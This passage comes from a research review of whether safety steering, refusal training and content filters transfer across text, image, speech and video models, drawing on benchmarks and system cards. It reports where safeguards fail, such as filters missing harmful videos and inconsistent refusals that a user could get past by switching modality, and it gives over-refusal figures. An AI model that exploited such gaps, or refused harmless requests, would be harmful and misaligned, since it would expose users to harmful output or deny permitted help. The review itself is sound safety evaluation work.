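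Part of the difficulty is deciding which layers in one model correspond to which in the other. Most methods match layers at the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a map that builds each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers, with weights that depend on the input. They tested 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For models of similar size, the mapped activation was closest to the target model's activation for the same text 83% of the time, compared with 73% when they matched layers by depth. The advantage was largest when the two models came from different families. The learned map also transferred refusal vectors much better than the alternatives. Pairs that included Gemma aligned worst under every method.

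Other results are weaker or less clear. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated vectors could steer a model, but native ones were stronger in most settings. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) injected translated activations into four varied models and concluded that transfer depends on the architecture. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal of 20 ordered pairs, in which translated vectors won 71.0% of comparisons, native vectors 68.0% and the baseline 65.7%. The translated vectors' lead was not statistically clear, and the native vectors did only slightly better than the baseline, so the test was unlikely to detect a failure to transfer.

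### From language models to image generators

Poppi and colleagues moved safety directions from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B into four image generators. To find each direction, they used 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from Chrabąszcz and colleagues' dataset. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a pavement and the unsafe one describes a bloodied corpse lying there. They averaged the language model's last-layer activations over each prompt's tokens, then took the average difference from the unsafe prompts to the safe ones.

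They fitted the maps on 27,000 harmless Wikipedia texts and picture captions. During generation they added $\alpha v_B$ to every token vector in the generator's text encoder, with $\alpha$ set to 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the other generators.

The table shows the percentage of 4,703 risky prompts that produced an image flagged by at least one of two detectors, one for nudity and one for a broader range of unsafe content. The number in brackets is the FID on harmless captions, where lower is better. The translated vectors come from Llama.

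| Vector added | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 (29.2) | 28.6 (34.5) | 38.4 (31.5) | 30.4 (31.7) |
| Random | 28.1 (31.8) | 29.9 (36.6) | 22.2 (42.1) | 17.1 (45.8) |
| Generator's own | 8.5 (35.3) | 9.6 (43.5) | 16.3 (34.6) | 9.1 (42.1) |
| Translated, ridge map | 11.0 (35.5) | 12.4 (42.4) | 17.1 (33.9) | 10.5 (42.2) |
| Translated, orthogonal map | 3.8 (34.4) | 3.5 (49.1) | 8.7 (43.1) | 0.2 (73.5) |

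The neural network did about as well as ridge regression, so a nonlinear map had no clear advantage. Vectors from Mistral and Llama gave similar results.

With the ridge map, Qwen3.5's vector was the least effective of the three on both FLUX models. It was the most effective by a small margin on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose text encoders also come from the Qwen family. This could mean that transfer is easier between related models. But Qwen3.5's vector also did less damage to the FLUX models' pictures, so it may just have changed those models' output less overall. Using larger source models made almost no difference for Qwen. For Llama and Mistral, it preserved image quality better but removed less unsafe content.

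Poppi and colleagues also tried a separate vector for each category of harm. When they chose the vector using the benchmark's category labels, fewer pictures were unsafe, and the pictures matched the prompts about as well. A deployed system would have to identify the category itself.

The video test used Wan2.2 and 286 prompts. With Llama's vector and the orthogonal map, unsafe output fell to about 7% at the highest steering strength. Poppi and colleagues compare this with about 75%, but that figure comes from steering in the opposite direction, so the reduction from the unsteered model is presumably smaller.

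### How much of the effect is damage?

A random vector reduced unsafe pictures by over 40% on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. It also made the pictures for harmless prompts much worse, and their CLIP similarity to the prompt fell from 0.332 to 0.279 on Qwen-Image and from 0.319 to 0.274 on Z-Image-Turbo. A generator that follows prompts badly will also produce fewer of the unsafe pictures it is asked for, so some of the reduction on these two models can happen without a safety direction.

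The orthogonal map's result on Z-Image-Turbo is mostly of this kind. Unsafe output fell to 0.2%, but FID rose from 31.7 to 73.5 and CLIP similarity fell to 0.249, lower than with the random vector. The orthogonal and ridge vectors have the same length after rescaling, so the extra damage must come from the direction. This is possibly because ridge regression learns how widely the encoder's activations normally vary along each axis, whereas a rotation can put much of the vector's length along axes where they hardly vary. Adding a vector of the same length would then give the image network far more unusual input.

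Comparing vectors that damaged image quality by similar amounts is fairer. On Qwen-Image, the orthogonal vector raised FID to 43.1 with 8.7% unsafe output, while the random vector raised it to 42.1 with 22.2% unsafe output. On Z-Image-Turbo, the ridge vector left less unsafe output than the random one and also damaged quality less. On FLUX.1-schnell, the random vector barely reduced unsafe output, so general disruption cannot explain the fall to 3.8%. Poppi and colleagues report only one random-vector result for each generator, with no measure of how much results vary between random vectors.

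The evidence that a translated vector can outperform the generator's own is weaker. On FLUX.1-schnell, 3.8% of outputs were unsafe with the orthogonal translated vector, compared with 8.5% with the native vector, and the translated vector's FID was slightly better. On a second set of 1,000 prompts, the native vector did better, with 4.0% unsafe outputs compared with 7.6% for the translated vector.

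The ridge results are the best evidence in the study. In all four generators, the translated vector removed nearly as much unsafe content as the native one, and the two FIDs were within about one point of each other, as we would expect if the map had found roughly the native direction. However, both vectors worsened FID by about eight to eleven points on FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo. The method also steers harmless prompts because it has no gate.

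### Transfer between readers of text

Poppi and colleagues steered the text encoders T5 in FLUX, Qwen2.5-VL in Qwen-Image, Qwen3 in Z-Image-Turbo and a multilingual T5 in Wan2.2. They left the image networks unchanged. Adding the safety vector is therefore much like rewriting the prompt before the image network draws it. HiRM's edited text encoder worked in a similar way. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention acts through the text representations and may leave unsafe mechanisms elsewhere in the generator.

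The transfer is still notable because T5 and Llama differ in architecture, tokeniser and training. A direction learned from unsafe prompts in one model can act as a safety direction in the other, even though the map between them was fitted only on harmless text. But this extends the results on transfer between language models more than it shows transfer from language to images.

The target generator's native vector requires only unsafe prompts, not unsafe pictures, and anyone who has those prompts can run them through the target's text encoder directly. This also limits the practical benefit that Poppi and colleagues stress, which is that a developer needs no unsafe data for the target generator. Translation saves effort mainly when the people who hold the unsafe prompts want to share a vector without sharing the prompts.

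### Reaching the visual part of a model

The nearest evidence beyond text encoders concerns ordinary objects. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, gave each word the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. This direction is $J^\top u$, where $u$ is the vector the model uses to score the word at its last layer, and $J$ describes the average effect of small changes at an earlier layer on the last layer. They fitted an orthogonal map between two models on some words and tested it on others.

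One test used a picture of two dogs side by side. It added a language model's direction from "dog" to "elephant" to the output of Qwen3-VL-2B's image encoder, but only for one half of the picture. Over 24 pairs of objects and four language models, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. Qwen3-VL's own vector succeeded every time, while a map fitted on mismatched words never did. A direction from text can therefore act on visual features before they reach the language backbone, at least in a model trained on pictures with text.

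Transfer was much weaker without that training. In image classifiers that had never seen text, a translated vector had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and about two thirds of that effect applied equally to closely related classes. Murphy and Brostow also used a translated vector to make SDXL draw a different object from the one in the prompt. This worked 55% of the time, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vector. They again applied the vector through the text encoders.

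A test on the denoiser would start with the same safety direction from a language model. Researchers would fit a map from the language model's activations for harmless prompts to the image-token activations of a generator such as FLUX, taken at a fixed layer and denoising step and averaged over several noise samples. They would then use the map to translate the safety direction and add the result only to the image tokens. FLUX's text and image tokens influence each other, so the image tokens would have to keep attending to an unsteered copy of the text stream, as in one of Meral and colleagues' experiments.

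A test would need to compare the translated vector with a native vector from the same image tokens, several random vectors and a vector translated with a map fitted on mismatched prompts, all at strengths that degrade harmless pictures equally. The native vector matters most because a weak result could mean that the translation was sound but the vector was applied in the wrong place. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that steering only the image network suppressed little unsafe content.

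Image editing would be a stricter test. If a user supplies an unsafe picture and asks only for brighter colours, the prompt contains nothing unsafe for a safer text encoding to correct. If a translated vector still made the result safer, it would have to be acting on the content of the picture.

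## What do these results show about shared representations?

Successful transfer is good evidence that many multimodal models handle text, images and speech with the same language component. It is much weaker evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. Most experiments on safety controls don't test that idea, because they transfer a vector within a single model that learned from both text and images.

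### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data and for different goals. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and captions are both shadows of the same events, so a model that learns enough from either should end up with a matching representation.

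A vision model and a language model can have activations of different lengths, so researchers compare relations between items instead of the raw numbers. Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They tested whether pictures that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model. Let $N_{\text{img}}(i)$ be the $k$ pictures nearest to picture $i$, and $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ the $k$ captions nearest to its caption. The score for $n$ pairs is the average overlap:

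$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

With 1,024 pairs and $k=10$, unrelated models would score about 0.01. The scores reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

The rise in similarity with model performance impressed people more than the amount of similarity did. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger models are more likely to find a good one, and that training favours simple solutions.

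They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some models learn by telling items that occur together from items paired at random. With enough data, the inner product of two activations in such a model approaches

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c.$$

If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes, and appear together in 5%, they co-occur five times as often as chance would predict, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.6. A model trained on pictures of the scenes and a model trained on descriptions of them would both learn this number, provided that the pictures and descriptions lose no information. In practice, captions lose a lot of information, and a picture cannot convey something like a belief in free speech. More detailed captions raised the agreement scores.

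### How much of the agreement survives

Part of the trend came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, on some measures, unrelated activation vectors look more alike the more dimensions they have. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, which tends to give higher scores to models with more layers. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers, so they can appear to converge even when they share nothing.

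Their correction shuffles the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeats the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. Let $\tau$ be a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.65 with a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises, but the corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.22.

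One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Correction reduced its correlation with language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

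*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It takes the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model and counts the links that appear in both networks. Agreement on this measure also grew with model ability after correction. When the distances had to match as well, agreement weakened at both the local and global scales.

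A harder problem for the hypothesis is that a collection of 1,024 pictures is too small for any picture to have close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 under comparable enlargement, so the collection's size can't fully explain the drop. With more candidates, a vision model may match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

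When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is fairly coarse. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models did not continue the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests.

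Vision and language models seem to represent broad categories similarly but differ in much of the detail within them. This similarity may be enough to transfer a safety direction that separates weapons from furniture. It is less promising for pictures whose danger depends on a small detail, though none of these studies measured harmful content. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also do not agree on what the models are converging towards.

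### A shared hub inside one model

The semantic hub hypothesis concerns a single model that handles several kinds of input, which makes it more relevant to most safety controls. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where some researchers believe that one brain region combines meaning from sight, sound and language. In a language model, the middle layers would play that role. The hypothesis predicts that a picture's activation is more similar to that of its own caption than to that of an unrelated caption:

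$$\mathrm{sim}\bigl(h(\text{picture}),h(\text{caption})\bigr)>\mathrm{sim}\bigl(h(\text{picture}),h(\text{other caption})\bigr).$$

This held in LLaVA and Chameleon, and a similar result held for sounds and their labels in the audio model SALMONN. Wu and colleagues also converted middle-layer activations into word scores. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word until the last layers. When LLaVA was given a plain coloured image, the word in its vocabulary closest to the activations was the name of the colour up to about a fifth of the time.

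Other results suggest that text and image representations are more separate. *The Narrow Gate* reports that the cosine similarity between text and image activations stayed below 0.10 throughout Chameleon, a model trained on both modalities from the start. In LLaVA, which was built on an already trained text model, the similarity rose from 0.2 to 0.5. In Chameleon, most information about an image also reached the text through a single token placed after the image. Blocking the text's access to that token hurt the model's answers more than blocking its access to all the image tokens did.

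The two findings about Chameleon are compatible because Wu and colleagues measured relative similarity. If a picture has a cosine similarity of 0.08 with its own caption and 0.03 with other captions, it is nearly perpendicular to all of them but still passes the hub test, because it is closer to its own caption than to the others.

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the components that three vision-language models use for the same task with images and with text. They used five tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or in a list of words. For each form of a task, they found a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance when the activations of all other components come from a different prompt. They then divided the number of components two circuits shared by the number of distinct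 components in the two combined, and corrected for chance. Before that correction, two circuits of 100 components with 30 in common would score 18%.

The actual average was also 18%. Overlap was close to zero for the components that process the picture or list, 12% for those that process the question and 38% for those that produce the answer. Yet Nikankin and colleagues could swap the question or answer components between the two circuits with little loss in performance, so different parts of the model were doing equivalent work. Swapping the components that process the picture or list reduced performance to the level of random components.

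Image activations became more like text activations in later layers, but by then the model had already passed on much of the information. Copying the later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. A similar delay could contribute to the late refusal signals that researchers found for some harmful pictures.

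### Three explanations of successful transfer

The developers started with a text model that could already refuse and fed image or speech inputs into it. This inherited backbone could explain why a text vector also works on those inputs.

*Passage through text* is another possibility. The model may turn speech into something like a transcript, or a picture into something like a caption. An image generator reads its prompt through a text encoder. This possibility doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model.

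*A matching arrangement* would mean that text and images occupy separate regions with similar internal layouts. The step from safe to harmful would then point in a similar direction in both regions, or a fitted map could recover one direction from the other. This explanation is the closest to the Platonic hypothesis.

The table shows what we should expect if only one explanation were true.

| Explanation | Transfer into a denoiser's image tokens | Transfer in models trained on all modalities from the start | Transfer of concepts with no words |
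|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited backbone | No | No particular reason to expect it | No |
| Passage through text | Only by way of the text | Yes, for anything the model puts into words | No |
| Matching arrangement | Yes, with a good map | Yes | Yes, if both modalities contain the concept |

A direction computed from text alone had almost the full effect on the tendency to refuse spoken requests. This fits well with the explanation that speech models inherit a text model as their backbone, but the same result would also be expected if speech were converted to text along the way. Both explanations are true by design for DeSTA2.5, one of the models that Foo and Lee tested, because its developers left the text model unchanged and gave it a transcript alongside the audio.

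The results for denoisers mostly favour the explanation that effects reach images through text. Translated safety vectors worked in image generators through the text encoder, and edited facts appeared in pictures more often when the model first wrote them down. Most of the improvement from the constant vectors that imitate reinforcement learning also disappeared when image tokens attended to an unsteered text stream. None of these experiments moved a safety direction from a language model into the image tokens, so the image tokens' representations could still be arranged in a matching way. Steering only the image network had a weak effect, but this doesn't rule out a match, because those interventions were fitted to the generator and involved no transfer.

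Models trained on all their modalities from the start give mixed evidence for shared representations. In Chameleon, Wu and colleagues replaced the activations of an image patch with the vector for a colour word, and the model reported the new colour. An inherited language backbone can't explain this result, because Chameleon was trained on text and images together. But AutoSteer found no layer of Chameleon where its detector worked well on harm shown only in images.

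The results for D'Incà and colleagues' refusal directions are also mixed. On unsafe images, the directions helped least in Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, which both learned from images early. That would be expected if transfer depends on an inherited backbone. But on video, Qwen3.5 gained far more than InternVL 3.5, so the pattern is weak evidence for that explanation.

Zeng and colleagues' vectors worked both from text to images and from images to text. But the team chose models that shared weights rather than models trained from scratch, so we can't tell from these results whether the vectors transferred because the models inherited the same backbone or because their representations were arranged in similar ways.

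Concepts with no words are the hardest to test, because researchers usually begin by naming the concept. In the closest cases tested, transfer mostly failed. A vector for camera height barely affected writing, and speech models often ignored a child's voice until told in writing that the speaker was a child. Both failures are consistent with transfer that depends on an inherited backbone or on passing information through text. But they are weak evidence, because camera height and childhood do have words, and left–right steering also failed even though "left" and "right" are very common words.

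The best evidence for a matching arrangement is that the image classifiers trained without text still responded to translated word vectors. Murphy and Brostow found that vectors from the classifiers also worked in language models, with 20% of the native effect. Transfer was positive in all 437 pairs of models. Neither an inherited backbone nor passage through text can explain this.

Language may still have had an indirect influence, because people had sorted the training pictures into named categories. The activations of vision models trained without such labels matched those of language models, but Murphy and Brostow found no such match in the directions that control output. Arranging pictures the same way internally therefore doesn't guarantee that two models will respond the same way to the same change to their activations.

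### What probes, working vectors and failures can prove

A probe can detect a concept in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that both rise for harmful requests, but later layers use only the first to decide whether to refuse. A probe on the second coordinate would be accurate, yet removing that coordinate would not affect refusals. Foo and Lee found a layer like this in Qwen2.5-Omni, where harmful speech was easy to detect but removing the corresponding direction had little effect.

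One failed removal is poor evidence that a model ignores a concept, because later layers may repair the damage. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the refusal margin fell by 6.0, compared with 0.1 for layer 8 alone. This doesn't prove that repair occurred, because layer 15 has a large effect by itself.

If a vector works, the model responds to changes in that direction, but text and images may still reach the response through different components, as the interchangeable but mostly separate circuits demonstrate. The vector might also work only by making a particular word more likely. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing Chameleon two colours and changing only one, since a bias towards a word should affect the answers about both.

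Murphy and Brostow's object vectors seem to do some of each. A translated vector made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 87% of ordinary photographs, but also in 26% of plain grey images, where there was no original object to change. On questions about an object's attributes that did not name the object, steering raised the share of answers matching the new object from 6% to 74%, which a bias towards one word would not easily do.

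A failed transfer can mean that the two systems share nothing, or that the researchers used a poor vector, map, layer or strength. Lin and colleagues' first speech vector increased harmful answers, probably because it pointed the wrong way, and some of the image vectors in Emu3.5 were weak even on images. When Murphy and Brostow fitted maps into Qwen3-VL's image encoder on the same 512 words, vectors based on their effect on the output changed the reported object 80% of the time, but vectors based on ordinary activations did so only 41% of the time.

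Changing the strength of a vector can even change which map works better. At a low strength, an unrestricted linear map changed the reported object 85% of the time, compared with 72% for a rotation. At a higher strength, the rotation reached 87%, while the linear map got worse. A negative result is therefore more convincing when researchers have tuned each vector's strength separately.

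## Can a safety test in one modality stand in for the others?

A text test usually can't stand in for tests with images, speech or video. A model can pass it and still give harmful answers when the same request arrives as a picture or a recording. The text test is most informative when the system converts non-text input into text before answering, or generates non-text output from a written answer.

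In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) safety-trained copies of the model MiniCPM-o 2.6 on four datasets. HH-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain only text, while VLGuard and SPA-VL pair text with images. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to requests that the model understood.

| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
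| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Training on HH-Harmless, VLGuard or SPA-VL gave equally good results on the text test. With an image and speech added, the model trained on HH-Harmless gave harmful answers 40% of the time, compared with 25% for VLGuard and 20% for SPA-VL. Text training helped in every form of the test, so its effect transferred, but the text score didn't show how much protection was missing. The datasets differ in more than modality, and the results come from a single model. The images also showed the request in writing, which models tend to refuse more readily than purely visual harm.

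### Do the same requests get the same decision?

To compare modalities fairly, researchers put the same request in several forms. Pan and colleagues put each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including text, synthetic speech, generated pictures, video and combinations of these. They compared average scores, which can hide much disagreement.

Suppose a model receives ten harmful requests, first in writing and then in speech. It refuses requests 1 to 8 in writing and requests 3 to 10 in speech. The refusal rate is 80% both times, but the model makes the same decision on only six requests. Someone who can choose between typing and speaking can get answers to four of the ten, although the model fails only twice in each test.

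If the two refusal rates are $p$ and $q$, the share of matching decisions can range from $|p+q-1|$ to $1-|p-q|$. When both rates are 80%, the range is 60% to 100%, so researchers have to count the matches. They also need to repeat each request in the same form, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes change its decision even when the request is identical.

Pan and colleagues' consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the average safety scores across the 24 forms. If the model in the example gives a harmful answer whenever it doesn't refuse, its two averages are equal, so $\sigma$ is zero and the consistency score is a perfect 1. A model can also get a high consistency score by being unsafe in every form. Unified-IO2 had the highest consistency score of the 11 models tested (0.83) and the lowest safety score (0.30).

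### Understanding, refusing and refusing too much

Pan and colleagues ask the model a separate, harmless question about what it perceives and count only the requests it understood, so that poor comprehension isn't mistaken for safety. If the model understands 60 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 15 of those 60, the plain attack success rate is 15% and the conditional rate, measured only on understood requests, is 25%. The conditional rates for two modalities may still cover different requests, since a model might understand only the simpler pictures. A stricter comparison would keep only the requests the model understood in both modalities.

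By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 7% of requests in a single modality, 20% in two, and 28% when requests combined sound, text and either pictures or video. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates rose less, from 7% to 9% and 11%. These rates are more reliable than the paper's combined safety score. For Gemini 3 Pro on the most complex inputs, the published score is 0.75, but the paper's formula and rates give about 0.64, and averaging over forms cannot explain the difference.

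Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to two audio models in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. They used 100 requests from each of 14 categories of harm, in writing and in one synthetic voice, and sorted the answers into four levels: refusal, harmless, risky with warnings, and plainly harmful. Among the spoken requests that the models understood, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50% and Qwen2-Audio 46%. Most of the other answers were harmless, and only 10% and 11% were risky or harmful, so the refusal rate alone would make both models look much less safe than they were.

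The study reports a "cross-modal safety inconsistency" of 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. It describes this as the relative loss of safety from text to speech but gives no formula, so the figures can't be read as the share of requests on which the decision changed. The language model that judged safety also chose the same safety level as a human reviewer for only 68% of a sample of 50 answers, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from noise in its labels.

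Measuring comprehension also helps explain why a model fails. *Safety for Whom?* pairs first-person video with spoken requests and asks the model separately what the user wants to do and who might be harmed. Gemini 3 Flash understood 71% of the harmful requests but helped with half of those it understood. More perception training would do little to prevent those failures. VITA-1.5 refused 26% of the requests but had not identified the harm in most of those it refused, so it may not refuse them when the wording changes.

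A third score has to cover harmless inputs. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,196 scenes, each combining an image, a sound and a remark. The scenes come in pairs, where a small change makes a safe scene unsafe. The best models classified about 64.5% of the scenes correctly, when guessing would give 50%. In the category of illegal harm, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled most scenes unsafe, so it recognised 73% of the unsafe scenes but only 33% of the safe ones.

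Luong and colleagues also replaced the images with written descriptions, and accuracy rose significantly in the models they tried. A text version of a multimodal test can therefore make a model look better than it is. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in audio models, raises the related objection that tests converted from text leave out acoustic cues.

### What OpenAI tests separately

GPT-4o processed text, images and sound in a single network, but the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, has separate evaluations, mainly of spoken conversation but also of text and images. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a classifier checked the model's speech as it was produced, to keep it to approved voices. The protections against erotic and violent speech did not extend to nonverbal sounds or sound effects, a gap that a text test could not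 have revealed.

By 2026 OpenAI had several models for these jobs. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images but produces only text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate test of forbidden requests that combine text and images, on which Astra generally did better than its predecessor. That test scores only whether the answers were safe, not whether Astra misread the images or refused harmless ones. OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful requests on the model without the safeguards, such as classifiers, that surround it in production, so the results describe the model more than the product.

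OpenAI ran separate safety training and evaluations for its GPT-Live voice models, released in July 2026. These models can delegate more complex work to another model, and OpenAI expects the result to reflect that model's safety training. It tests the voice models with delegation enabled, as users will encounter them. This is a sensible way to check that safety carries over, but a single combined score wouldn't show which model had failed.

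Image output depends much more on safeguards outside the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks. A language model screens the request, then a second model examines all text and images sent to the generator and inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to produce forbidden images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new generators, 77% of the prompts produced a safe picture, the checks blocked 22%, and 1.1% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user.

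For sexual content, the checks blocked 89% of the prompts and only 10% led to a safe picture, so protection in this category comes almost entirely from the checks. The published figures don't separate requests blocked before a picture was generated from pictures blocked afterward. Since every prompt aimed at a forbidden image, the test can't measure how often the system blocks harmless requests.

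OpenAI also adapted its text tests of dangerous biological and cyber knowledge for these generators instead of assuming that the text results applied. It asked them to draw a picture containing their reasoning and a final answer, then graded that answer. Neither generator reached the threshold for high risk.

### Filters need their own tests

A filter outside the model can fail on a new modality, just as the model itself can. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as filters for incoming requests. On average, the models flagged 86% of harmful texts, 90% of harmful recordings and 89% of harmful images, but only 42% of harmful videos without text or sound. They flagged 93% when text and speech were added to the video, probably because the words revealed the harm.

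Only two filters flagged nearly all the harmful videos, but both also flagged about half of a set of blank ones, so their high detection rates partly reflect a tendency to label videos unsafe regardless of content. Qwen3-Omni, an ordinary multimodal model used as a filter, flagged 13% of the harmful videos. After Wang, Chen and colleagues trained it on safety examples in text, images and audio, it flagged 46%, so some of the training carried over to video. But its false alarm rate on harmless videos paired with suspicious-sounding instructions rose from 16% to 37%.

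Even a filter trained on video can miss most harmful videos. *OmniGuard* (2025) aimed to test whether safety knowledge transfers to modalities that a filter has not been trained on. The larger OmniGuard filter had been trained on video, but in *Omni-UBench* it flagged only 26% of the harmful videos.

### Shared strengths and shared weaknesses

If text and speech had nearly identical activations, a developer could learn much more about speech from a text test. But Chen, Yu and colleagues found in *The Alignment Curse* (2026) that closer alignment between text and speech can also let weaknesses transfer from one to the other. They call alignment a sufficient condition for this transfer, but not the only cause.

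Part of their argument applies to any behaviour, good or bad. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{speech}}$ be the distributions of a model's activations for the same requests in the two forms. If the later layers treat both alike and $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{speech}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{text}})\le\delta$, where KL measures how far one distribution is from the other, then the rate of any kind of answer can differ by at most

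$$\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

With $\delta=0.02$ the limit is 10 percentage points. If 2% of written requests led to harmful answers, at most 12% of spoken ones would. With $\delta=2$ the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The limit also applies only to averages, so the model could still refuse different requests in each form, as in the example with ten requests.

Xu and colleagues' training makes a model's representations of pictures more like those of their captions. To the extent that this works, the model should treat a picture as it treats the caption, so it should also repeat its mistakes on text, such as answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The training is still worthwhile when refusal is much stronger for text than for images, as it was in the models they studied. However, a single flaw in the text model can then affect every type of input, as can a single repair.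 This makes an outside filter built on a different model more valuable, because it is less likely to have the same flaw.

At one extreme, a system transcribes speech and passes on only the words. If the transcript is accurate, a text test fully covers the system's answers. But the system can't respond to anything in the voice beyond the words.

### What to check after a text-only fix

If the new modality is an input, the fix has a fair chance of carrying over, because the same language backbone usually writes the answer. The first check is to give the model the same requests in the new form and compare its decision and comprehension on each request across the two forms. The developer also needs requests where the danger comes from something other than the words, such as the child's voice in *VoxSafeBench*, and harmless inputs that resemble the harmful ones.

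Combinations of modalities also need their own tests. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, seven of the 11 models were least safe when a picture or video came with both speech and text. The others were least safe with a picture and text or with speech and text, so no single combination was the hardest test for every model. Developers have to repeat all these tests after further training, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful spoken requests.

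If the new modality is an output, whether a text safety test can stand in for it depends largely on whether the system produces that output from a written answer. *Safety for Whom?* compared written and spoken answers to the same spoken requests. In MiniCPM-o and VITA-1.5, which use separate speech modules, the rates of unsafe answers in writing and speech differed by less than half a percentage point. In Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which generates audio tokens itself, the rate was 66% in writing and 73% in speech. The researchers transcribed the speech before judging it, so the comparison covers only the words. Checking for imitated voices and disturbing sounds requires testing the audio itself.

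Developers can infer least about generated pictures from a text-only fix, because its effect may never reach the image generator. In UniKE, for example, edited facts seldom changed the pictures the models generated. The developer has to examine the pictures themselves, once with the outside checks off to learn what the generator will produce and once with them on to learn what users will see. Both runs should include harmless requests.
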